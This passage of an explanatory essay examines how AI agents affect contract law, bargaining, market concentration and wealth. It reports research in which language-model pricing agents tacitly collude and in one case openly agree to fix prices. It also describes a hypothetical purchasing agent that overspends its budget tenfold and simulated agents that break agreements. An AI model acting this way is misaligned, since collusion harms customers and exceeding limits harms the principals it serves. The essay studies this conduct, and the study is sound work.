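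Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the refund. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected that argument. Business Law Today reports that it also held that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, roughly the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare.

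The Air Canada decision gives only limited support for binding companies to their agents' contracts. The tribunal handles small claims, is not a court, and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that Air Canada lost because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". This is negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody relies on, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

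### A $100,000 order on a $10,000 budget

Suppose Nora tells her company's AI purchasing agent to spend at most $10,000 on lamps. The agent orders 10,000 lamps at $10 each, and she finds out when the wholesaler sends an invoice for $100,000.

If a human employee had placed the order, a court would first ask about actual authority, which covers whatever the employee reasonably believed Nora wanted. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant probably has authority to choose the more expensive courier because the instruction left the method open. But an employee told to spend "at most $10,000" could not reasonably believe they had permission to spend $100,000.

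Apparent authority might still bind Nora's company. It exists when a principal's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe the agent has authority. If Nora had introduced the employee as her head of purchasing and paid several earlier invoices for $80,000, the wholesaler could rely on that, and a private limit would not protect her. Without apparent authority, the wholesaler could usually claim its loss from the employee.

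An AI agent has no money of its own, so that last claim would be worthless. If courts treated the software exactly like an employee who had exceeded his authority, the wholesaler would bear the loss. The Model Law's starting point is instead that the order is the company's, whatever Nora told the agent, because a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of what the system does.

An optional article makes an exception to this rule. The wholesaler could not rely on the order if Nora's company could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The table shows how this article might apply, assuming that Nora's company could not reasonably have expected the order.

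| What the wholesaler knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company often orders about $90,000 of stock | The company is bound |
| The order came with a signed spending limit of $10,000 | The wholesaler cannot rely on the order |
| The company had never ordered more than $8,000 of stock | Uncertain, though the wholesaler should probably have asked |
| Both sides had agreed to platform rules that reverse erroneous trades | The platform's rules apply |

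Nora could also fail to meet the first condition if her agent had overspent twice before, because she could then reasonably have expected it to happen again. The condition may become harder to meet as businesses learn what kinds of mistakes agents make.

Even if the company is bound, it does not lose the full $100,000, because it gets the lamps. If Nora wanted 1,000 and can sell the other 9,000 for only $6 each, the company loses $36,000. If she cancels the extra 9,000 before they ship, the wholesaler might claim its lost profit, which would be about $18,000 if it would have made $2 on each lamp. She should not sell the extra lamps while disputing the order, since a court could treat the sale as accepting the order.

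Nora could try to recover the loss from the firm that supplied the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims open, but Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim any guarantee that the agent will work perfectly, as software terms already do.

The case would be harder if Nora had set no limit and only told the agent to "make $1 million", because it would be hard to say which orders exceeded its authority. Hadfield and Koh point out that agency law limits a principal's liability to actions within the agent's authority, and that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. They expect that AI agents will need new liability rules.

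### Can software enforce the limit itself?

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat AI agents like human ones. The law controls human agents partly through penalties, such as lost pay and personal liability, but these do not deter software. Agency is also legally based on mutual consent, and software cannot agree to act for somebody.

They argue that engineering can serve many of the same purposes, sometimes better. AI agents deal with other systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what information one program must send another. A wholesaler's API could require a signed spending limit with every order and reject any order above it. A human buyer can lie about his authority, but an agent without a valid signature could not complete the purchase. Bank alerts and chargebacks, which reverse card payments, would give Nora further chances to stop a mistake.

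This works well where sellers have built such checks. Google's payment mandates work in a similar way. But many APIs check only that an order is complete and correctly formatted, and a mistaken order for $100,000 can pass that check. When wholesalers ship on credit, as they often do, there is no card payment for a bank to block. Sellers profit from large orders, so they may not ask about limits unless they would bear the loss for not asking.

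Spending limits would not make an agent loyal. A human who buys on a principal's behalf must put the principal's interests first and may not take secret payments from suppliers. The company that provides an AI agent might also sell advertising to suppliers, which could affect the agent's recommendations. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to meet duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest. They describe this as "soft law", which governments do not directly enforce, so Nora would still depend on the developer to train the agent well.

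### Why contracts leave gaps

A contract cannot cover everything that might happen. Nora's one-year agreement with the wholesaler might set prices and delivery dates but not mention a strike at the port. Contracts leave such gaps partly because a clause is worth adding only if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of writing and negotiating it.

Suppose a clause about strikes would prevent a $10,000 dispute that has a 1% chance of happening. The clause would save $100 on average, so it isn't worth $300 of a lawyer's time, but it is worth adding if two agents can draft and agree on it for $2. At that price, it would be worth adding even if the dispute had a 0.05% chance of happening, since it would still save $5 on average.

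Contracts between agents may therefore become much longer, but some gaps would remain. Nobody can write a clause about an event they haven't imagined, and terms such as "good quality" are hard to define even in a long contract. A contract with 500 clauses could also contain a bad one that neither Nora nor her agent noticed. Even a contract without gaps might not be what she wanted, because her instructions to the agent have gaps too.

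People fill many gaps in contracts informally. Hadfield and Koh describe relational contracts, understandings that no court would enforce but that people keep because they value the future relationship. If a strike delays the lamps by two weeks, the wholesaler calls Nora and she accepts the delay because she may need a favour next year. If they cannot agree, a court can decide what was reasonable, but suing over a late delivery is rarely worth the cost.

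Agents may handle such situations badly because developers typically train them for narrower goals. The agents in Anthropic's vending machine business gave too many refunds, while the model that won Andon Labs' simulation broke 11 agreements. Human judgment can still correct some errors. Desai and Riedl mention a founder who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. An agent might have done the same, but only if its instructions or training gave it a reason to protect customers' trust.

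Reputation also works differently for software. A wholesaler that cheats one shop may lose the business of others, but a company can delete a dishonest agent and start a new copy with no history. Records would therefore be more useful if they covered the company as well as the agent. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a blacklist forever. They cite theoretical work in which long records lead buyers to concentrate on a few established agents, and in which cooperation can collapse if agents can falsify their histories.

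Software has a way to build trust that people lack, because one program can read another's code. Suppose Nora and a wholesaler will trade only once. She would gain by not paying and the wholesaler would gain by not shipping, whatever the other did, so a purely selfish pair would not trade. Now suppose each must act through a program, and each program can read the other's code. Each cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Neither side can gain by rewriting its program to cheat, because the other program would then refuse to trade.

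This result, which Hadfield and Koh trace to work by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, is hard to apply to current AI agents. Nobody can read a language model's hundreds of billions of numbers and reliably predict whether it will pay. A company could also show one model and run another. Short programs that only hold and release money are much easier to check.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that transfers assets when certain conditions are met. Nora's agent might lock $10,000 in one that pays the wholesaler when the shipping company's tracking data shows that the lamps have arrived. Under an ordinary contract, Nora could refuse to pay, and the wholesaler would have to sue. The smart contract removes that risk for the wholesaler, but it would also pay for a delivery of broken lamps unless it included a condition about quality.

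A smart contract is not always a contract in the legal sense. The UNCITRAL guide notes that the code often just carries out an agreement whose terms are written elsewhere. If the code does contain the terms, the Model Law prevents a court from rejecting the contract for that reason alone. The ordinary rules on interpretation and mistake still apply.

Muttoni and Zhao (2025), in *Agent TCP/IP*, propose a system in which agents would negotiate such agreements themselves. One agent requests data, and the other offers a licence that might allow read-only use and set a 5% royalty on resale. The first agent can propose changes, and it accepts the terms by creating a permanent blockchain token, which makes the agreement binding. A "legal wrapper" is meant to let courts enforce it as well. They claim this would create "legal personhood for agents", but two private parties cannot make software a legal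 person by contract.

The proposal comes from the foundation behind the blockchain it would use. It describes a design and does not show that agents can negotiate well. In its deliberately simplified sample code, the agent selling the data accepts any royalty the buyer suggests, even zero.

Smart contracts can also produce results that neither side wants. Suppose the lamps arrive, but the shipping company has gone bankrupt and stopped sending tracking data. The wholesaler doesn't get paid, and Nora can't get the $10,000 back to pay another way. With an ordinary contract, they could solve the problem in a phone call. If nobody can change the code, a court could order Nora's company to pay from other funds, but it could not unlock the money. The two sides could avoid this by giving someone the power to override the code, but they would then have to trust that person, which the smart contract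 was supposed to make unnecessary.

A court may rule that a mistaken trade must stand, even when it can be reversed. In 2017, a technical failure on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had gained from them, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. No human had made the trades, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, before the failure. One of the five judges disagreed, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognised a mistake.

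The same disagreement could decide who pays for Nora's $100,000 order if the wholesaler also uses an agent. Under the majority's approach, she would probably struggle to show that the wholesaler knew about the mistake, since nobody there saw the order. But unlike B2C2's program, an agent that runs on a language model can detect a strange order, so a court might expect more of it. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to judge a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

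### Do better agents get better prices?

Suppose each lamp costs the wholesaler $6 and is worth $10 to Nora. Both gain from any price in between, so they have $4 to divide. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value for them with each round of delay. If a deal one round later is worth a fraction *a* of its present value to the side that offers first, and a fraction *b* to the other, the first side gets this share of the gain:

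(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

If both fractions are 0.9 and Nora's agent offers first, she gets about 53% of the $4 and pays $7.89 per lamp. If she loses less from delay, so that her fraction is 0.95, she gets 69% and pays $7.24. The lower price would save her about $6,500 on 10,000 lamps.

Negotiators can therefore benefit from appearing patient. Hadfield and Koh note that people have long gained an advantage by sending a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are. A human with exactly the right temperament is hard to find, but a company may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. The other side can do the same. If Nora's agent refuses to pay more than $7 and the wholesaler's refuses to accept less than $9, they will not trade, and the two sides lose a possible gain of $4 per lamp. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which both sides choose ever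 more stubborn agents.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects the price. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 experiment in which language models bargained broadly as Rubinstein's theory predicts, and a 2025 experiment that found "large disparities" in how well different agents obtained the best deals. Users of stronger models therefore probably get better terms when agents bargain one to one, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much a real business would save.

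A small advantage could still add up. If a better agent cut purchase costs by 3%, a retailer that buys $10 million of stock a year would save $300,000, while Nora would save $3,000 on $100,000. If the agent cost $5,000 a year, only the retailer would gain from buying it. A small fee per negotiation, instead of an annual price, would make it worthwhile for Nora too. She might not realise how much a weaker agent was costing her, because a 5% discount looks good if she doesn't know that a rival got 8%.

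Much of the advantage of a better agent would disappear if everyone had one. If Nora and the wholesaler both bought better agents, the price might not change, and the AI developer would collect two fees. Better bargaining also matters less when sellers compete. If several wholesalers offered the same lamp for about $6.10, even a weak agent could get a good price by comparing offers. A strong agent would be most valuable to a buyer with only one or two suppliers.

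## Would autonomous firms make markets more concentrated?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most sales in a market. In economic theory, AI agents could reduce it by making small businesses cheaper to start, or increase it by letting well-run companies grow much larger than they can now. A mixture seems most likely, with many small firms selling to customers and a few large companies supplying the AI models and platforms those firms depend on. Prices may stay high even with many sellers, since pricing agents in experiments often keep prices high without being told to.

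### Make it or buy it?

In Coase's theory of the firm, a company does a task itself when that costs less than buying it, including transaction costs. Suppose Nora's lamp company needs a year of product photography. An employee would cost $30,000 in pay and equipment and $10,000 in management time, or $40,000 in total. A specialist studio would charge $27,000, but finding it, agreeing terms and checking its work would cost another $16,000, bringing the total to $43,000. Nora saves $3,000 by hiring the employee.

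AI agents could reduce both the cost of managing an employee and the cost of dealing with a studio. The table shows how Nora's decision changes with the size of each reduction.

| Effect of AI | Cost in-house | Cost from the studio | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $43,000 | In-house |
| Both costs fall by half | $35,000 | $35,000 | Neither |
| Managing falls by 20%, buying by 75% | $38,000 | $31,000 | Studio |
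| Managing falls by 90%, buying by 25% | $31,000 | $39,000 | In-house |

Coase's theory alone cannot predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller. That depends on whether AI reduces the cost of buying from other firms more than the cost of organizing work internally, and the answer may differ between industries such as photography and accounting.

Firm size and market concentration are also different things. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, which *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) uses as an example of how much a small team can do with software. A conglomerate with 100,000 employees might have only 2% of sales in each of fifty markets. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

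### Why firms might become smaller

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. If that happens, Nora could buy services she now handles herself, and a photographer could sell to hundreds of small shops without a sales department.

Agents that shop for consumers might also help small sellers, because an agent looking for a lamp could compare every seller, including those a person may miss by checking only the first few search results. Shahidi and colleagues think agents would also be harder to sway with advertising that contains no useful information, which would make a large advertising budget less of an advantage.

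Easier searching and communication may not make markets more competitive. Online shopping largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists had expected it to. When products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, because a buyer whose agent has found exactly the lamp she wants is less willing to accept a cheaper one. Easy communication can also produce more messages than recipients can handle. Employers already receive large numbers of AI-written job applications, and a wholesaler that gets 10,000 automated enquiries a day might deal only with companies it already knows.

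Klein and Wieczorek argue that shared technical standards will make it practical to divide work among many small suppliers. If a business uses *n* suppliers and every pair needs its own software connection, it has to maintain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten suppliers and 4,950 for a hundred. If each supplier connects once to a common protocol instead, the number of connections equals the number of suppliers.

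Somebody still has to check the suppliers' work. Checking is affordable if the business can reuse the same tests for many jobs, such as testing that every photograph has the right dimensions. It becomes expensive when each supplier's work has to agree with everyone else's, as in a company's central accounts, where one wrong entry affects many others. Klein and Wieczorek expect their argument to fail in such cases.

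They also accept that AI makes large companies easier to manage. They think which effect is stronger depends on how quickly an industry's knowledge goes out of date. Knowledge changes quickly in law, medicine and software, so firms there would shrink. A legal specialist, for example, can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients. Methods in logistics and manufacturing change more slowly, so firms there might grow.

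Klein and Wieczorek predict that even where firms shrink, there will be a few massive "orchestrators", companies that pass customers' requests to the right specialists. Mid-sized firms that both pass on requests and do the specialist work would struggle. An orchestrator that also controlled suppliers' reputations and prices could charge them heavily for access to customers, and the market would become concentrated again. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of business, and they have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes.

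### Why a few firms might grow very large

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding, so something must limit its growth. Hadfield and Koh point to the difficulty of managing employees, who can communicate only so fast, often know more than they can explain, and may avoid work when nobody is watching. These limits seem to come from human nature, and companies run by AI might not have them.

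In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. They would pass what they learned to a central AI, which would use it to direct the whole company. A company could also copy a successful team and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. If a firm can reproduce any skill internally, it has little reason to pay another firm's mark-up.

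Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a company needs profits and losses to judge its plans, and a very large one may gradually lose track of what customers want. He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can.

Copying AI managers also copies their mistakes, as happened with the two agents in Anthropic's vending machine business. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across a firm or an economy. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

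Rivals may be able to copy the same managers, too. If Nora and a global retailer can rent the same AI, neither will be better managed than the other. The retailer's advantage would have to come from something Nora cannot rent, which Patel expects to be industry-specific data and knowledge. Other carmakers could hire Tesla's engineers, for example, but they would not get the records of millions of hours of driving that Tesla used to train its software.

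Such an advantage could grow over time. Hadfield and Koh describe "automation feedback loops", in which agents produce data as they work and the firm uses it to improve every copy at once. A retailer with a thousand shops would collect far more data than Nora. Hadfield and Koh also cite a theoretical model in which AI makes it cheaper for one company to maintain many skills. Beyond a certain point, the economy in the model switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries.

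*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if everyone told equally capable agents to earn the highest return, the luckiest investors would grow fastest and merge with the rest until a single conglomerate owned nearly everything. This requires that companies never become less efficient as they grow, which the post assumes but does not demonstrate. It also requires governments to allow the mergers.

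### How many firms can a market support?

A standard model of competition makes it possible to compare these forces. Suppose the demand for lamps is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number sold each year, in thousands. Every firm pays *c* to supply each lamp and a fixed cost *F*, in thousands of dollars a year, however many it sells. Each firm chooses how many lamps to sell, taking the other firms' quantities as given. With *n* identical firms:

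1. Each firm sells (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)) thousand lamps.
2. The price is *c* + (*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1).
3. Each firm earns (*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²), in thousands of dollars, before paying its fixed cost.

New firms enter as long as these earnings cover *F*. Setting the two equal gives the approximate number of firms:

*n* = (*a* − *c*) / √(*bF*) − 1

The table uses *a* = 120, *b* = 1 and *c* = 20.

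| Fixed cost per year | Number of firms | Each firm's market share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 19 | About 5% | $25 |
| $100,000 | 9 | About 11% | $30 |
| $400,000 | 4 | 25% | $40 |

If agents reduced the fixed cost of running a lamp company from $100,000 to $25,000, the number of firms would rise from nine to 19. If every firm instead had to develop its own AI, raising the fixed cost to $400,000, only four would remain.

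Prices can fall even when a market becomes more concentrated. Suppose the expensive AI also reduces the cost of supplying a lamp from $20 to $5. The market still supports only four firms, but the price is $28, less than the $30 customers paid when there were nine.

That result depends on the four firms competing. If they acted as a single firm, they would charge $62.50. The model also assumes identical firms and products, so it leaves out brands, locations and any data advantage a large retailer might have.

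### Who pays the fixed cost of AI?

Training a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which an agent runs, is mostly a fixed cost, which the developer pays before serving any customers. Shahidi and colleagues note that running agents involves mostly variable costs, because each task uses computing power.

Nora would rent a model and pay for each task, so the developer's huge fixed cost of training it would become a small variable cost for her. Her own fixed costs would include connecting the agent to her stock records, testing it and setting up the company. The costs of checking its work and paying for its mistakes would rise with sales. Klein and Wieczorek point out that the cost of a mistake depends on the value of the transaction, so it does not fall when computing becomes cheaper.

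Renting also isn't always cheap, since Andon Market's AI bill was about as large as its sales.

In the entry model, if developers have high fixed costs and shops have low ones, many shops could come to depend on a few developers. Suppose 19 lamp companies, each with fixed costs of $25,000, all rent agents from one developer, which then raises its fee by $10 per lamp. The number of companies falls to 17 and the price of a lamp rises from $25 to $35. The developer collects an extra $850,000 a year, while the lamp companies only cover their costs. The market would still look competitive to someone who counted only the lamp companies, even though they all depend on one developer.

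The developer could not charge the extra $10 if its customers could easily switch to another developer. "Open-weight" models, which a company can download and run itself, would also limit the fee. But switching may be difficult if the agent's memory and the shop's customer records stay with the developer. A developer can also refuse to serve a rival. The LessWrong post cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company restricts competitors' use of its tools because it believes it is ahead of them.

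Online marketplaces might gain similar power. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that shoppers bring from agents that a marketplace provides. A marketplace's agent would be convenient and could use the marketplace's data, but it might steer shoppers towards the products that earn the marketplace most. The marketplace could also block outside agents. If most lamp buyers used the marketplace's agent, Nora would have to accept the marketplace's terms no matter how many lamp companies there were.

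Shahidi and colleagues think the market for agents might become as concentrated as the market for models if companies that sell agents turn out to need their own foundation models.

### Do pricing agents compete?

A seller that cuts its price usually gains customers, but its rivals may respond by cutting theirs. If every seller expects this, they can all keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

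*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would do the same. Two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each set the price of a different firm's product for 300 rounds. After each round, each copy received both prices but only its own sales and profit. The copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit and could not message each other. With the costs and demand in the experiment, a product that cost $1 to make would have sold for about $1.47 under competition and about $1.92 under a monopoly.

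The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in their instructions had a large effect on how much more. When the instructions repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Adding a reminder that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, though still above the competitive price.

Fish and colleagues also found part of the cause by returning to earlier points in the experiment and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the study reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

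Later experiments show that the effect depends heavily on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an open-source Chinese model, and told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to consider only immediate profit.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
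| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers mostly reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller also reduced prices. High fixed costs could therefore harm customers both by leaving fewer firms and by making it easier for the remaining ones to keep prices high.

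Five sellers may not always be enough, however. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The four largest firms, with 95% of the market between them, consistently raised the price by producing less than the competitive amount, while the smallest firm produced more. The model and the type of market were both different, so this result does not contradict the one for DeepSeek-R1, but it casts doubt on any rule about a safe number of sellers.

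Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys the cheapest, so competition should push the price almost down to cost. Agents that set a new price every round, using a full record of their rivals' prices, still kept prices high. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the competing agents all received only a summary of past results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds.

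How a company sets up its agent can therefore matter as much as the model or the instructions. Consulting a language model for every price is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods may prefer to update prices only occasionally, which might incidentally benefit their customers.

A company could also make its agent more collusive without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly improved the agents' instructions. The agents learned to keep prices more stable and continued to do so in new markets with different demand. But Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

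Agents that can talk to each other may form an open cartel. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent tried a higher price and the two others quickly followed, step by step. In another, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices, although nobody had told them to cooperate. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products divided the market between them. Such deals can break down, as they did in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

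These experiments usually fix the number of sellers. In a real market, high prices would attract new ones, and a firm like the $25,000 lamp company in the entry model could open quickly. Tacit collusion is therefore probably a greater danger where entry is expensive or where a marketplace controls access to customers.

### Why competition law fits this badly

In the United States, the main law against cartels bans agreements that restrain trade. EU law also covers looser coordination between companies. Nora and a rival would break the law if they agreed to charge $40 for a lamp, but generally not if each separately chose that price because she expected the other to match any cut. A practical reason judges make this distinction is that it is hard to order a company to ignore what it knows about its rivals.

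Two pricing agents can reach a price of $40 without meeting, exchanging messages or their owners intending it. Bichler and colleagues therefore avoid the word "collusion", which has a specific legal meaning. The price harms customers as much as if the owners had agreed on it, but a prosecutor would have no agreement to present in court.

Looking for suspicious instructions would not solve the problem, because the instructions in the experiments by Fish and colleagues looked harmless. The version that led to higher prices only repeated that the agent should protect profits. Bichler and colleagues argue that an auditor would also need to examine what data the agent sees and how often it sets prices. Companies have a reason to keep such details private. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's warning that publishing information about a pricing algorithm could look like communication with competitors.

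Some cases fit existing law better. If agents agree on a price in messages to each other, investigators could find the messages, although they would still have to connect the agreement to the companies. Authorities could also target data sharing. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, over the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues think their results support that approach, because unequal access to data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%.

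Hadfield and Koh warn of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. The firms might never contact each other, and each could say it simply bought the most profitable product. Whether this counted as an agreement would probably depend on what the firms and the developer knew.

Officials have warned companies against blaming their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Such warnings may encourage companies to monitor their agents, but they do not make tacit collusion illegal.

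Governments could also try to prevent the conditions that allow pricing algorithms to collude. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give more sellers the same pricing objectives. They also favour policies that encourage a variety of algorithms. Neither measure would require proof of an agreement. Not every kind of variety helps much, though, since pairing a large model with a small one barely reduced prices.

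### What real markets show so far

The best evidence on prices comes from software older than today's agents. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms around 2017, and Keppo and colleagues cite a study which found that profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted them. This matches the experiments in which different types of seller competed more fiercely. But petrol is an unusually simple product and its prices are visible from the road, so the finding may not apply to other markets.

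Fish and colleagues cite another study that found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may already have differed from others, for example by having strong brands, so the comparison does not prove that AI raised their mark-ups. Several large companies have since started to use generative AI for pricing, including Delta Air Lines and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent for large-scale public data to be available.

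There is even less evidence on the number and size of firms. Stripe's figure for solo founders fits the prediction of many tiny businesses, but it does not measure how many markets gained a lasting competitor.

Large firms were already gaining market share before AI agents existed. Klein and Wieczorek cite work from 2020 on "superstar" firms, which used technology to expand with relatively few employees. If concentration rises over the next few years, agents may be only part of the reason.

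A better test would follow the same markets over several years and record which firms enter, which close and how sales are divided. It would compare markets where agents do much of the work with markets where they do little. It would also need to record which companies supply the agents. If 19 lamp companies replaced nine but all of them rented the same agent, lamp sales figures alone would show more competition but not the companies' shared dependence on one supplier.

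## Who would end up with the wealth?

Today, AI agents don't legally own what they earn, so the people who already own companies, data centres and other assets would probably gain most at first. Governments could spread the gains through taxes or public funds, but only while they still have the power to tax the owners. AI systems could also come to hold much of the wealth, either because the law lets them own property or because people stop deciding how to use their own property.

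### Why machines can raise the capital share

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. Suppose Nora's lamp company has twelve employees and earns $900,000 a year after paying for materials. It pays $600,000 in wages and keeps $300,000, so its capital share is one third. If an AI agent that costs $100,000 a year replaces the employees, Nora keeps $800,000. Most of the other $100,000 probably goes to the owners of the AI model and the data centres it runs on, so very little of the company's income still goes to workers.

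A whole economy works differently, because the twelve employees may find other jobs. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that machines have usually made workers more valuable. A person with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As companies accumulate hammers, each new one earns less, and the workers who can use them earn more. This helps explain why the capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, although it recently reached 44% in US businesses outside farming.

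A robot that swings its own hammer doesn't need another pair of hands. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and companies respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In a standard model with elasticity *σ*, multiplying the amount of capital per worker by *k* multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by:

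*k*^((*σ* − 1) / *σ*)

The table shows what happens to a capital share of one third if nothing else changes.

| Elasticity | Capital share with 10 times the capital per worker | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Capital's actual share of income has not collapsed as it does in the table's first row, probably because new technology kept making each worker more productive. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once machines can do nearly all work. But if a few important services still needed people, spending would move towards those services, and workers' share of income could even increase.

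### Trammell and Patel's prediction

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, reckless heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because wages rose as capital accumulated, but probably right about a future in which machines replace workers.

Their prediction starts from how unequally people own assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in listed companies it is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. If nearly all income came from capital, income would therefore become at least as unequal as wealth.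 The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Poorer households also tend to own assets that are less likely to gain from AI. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help produce robots or computer chips. The fastest-growing AI companies may also stay private, which would keep most small investors out. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

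Inequality would then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. New entrepreneurs have often become richer than the owners of old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the best entrepreneurs are AI systems that rich people own. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour. Almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved the most.

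Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if people had no advantage over machines at anything, even a relative one, or if capital kept growing forever. For capital to keep growing, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward the investor for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value in a year and investors want a 3% return, the chips must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that level, investors stop adding capital, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

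This is a good objection to the prediction that workers' share of income will fall to zero, but not to the prediction that inequality will rise. Suppose people owned all capital as unequally as they now own listed shares. The top 1%'s income from capital would then be 18% of national income if the capital share were one third, and 38% if it were 70%.

The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but doubts those assumptions, which include that people will keep control of advanced AI and that governments will protect private property however much someone owns. He also doubts that inequality would matter much in itself if everyone were rich. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the worry that rich people will turn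 their wealth into political power.

### How quickly could a small group pull ahead?

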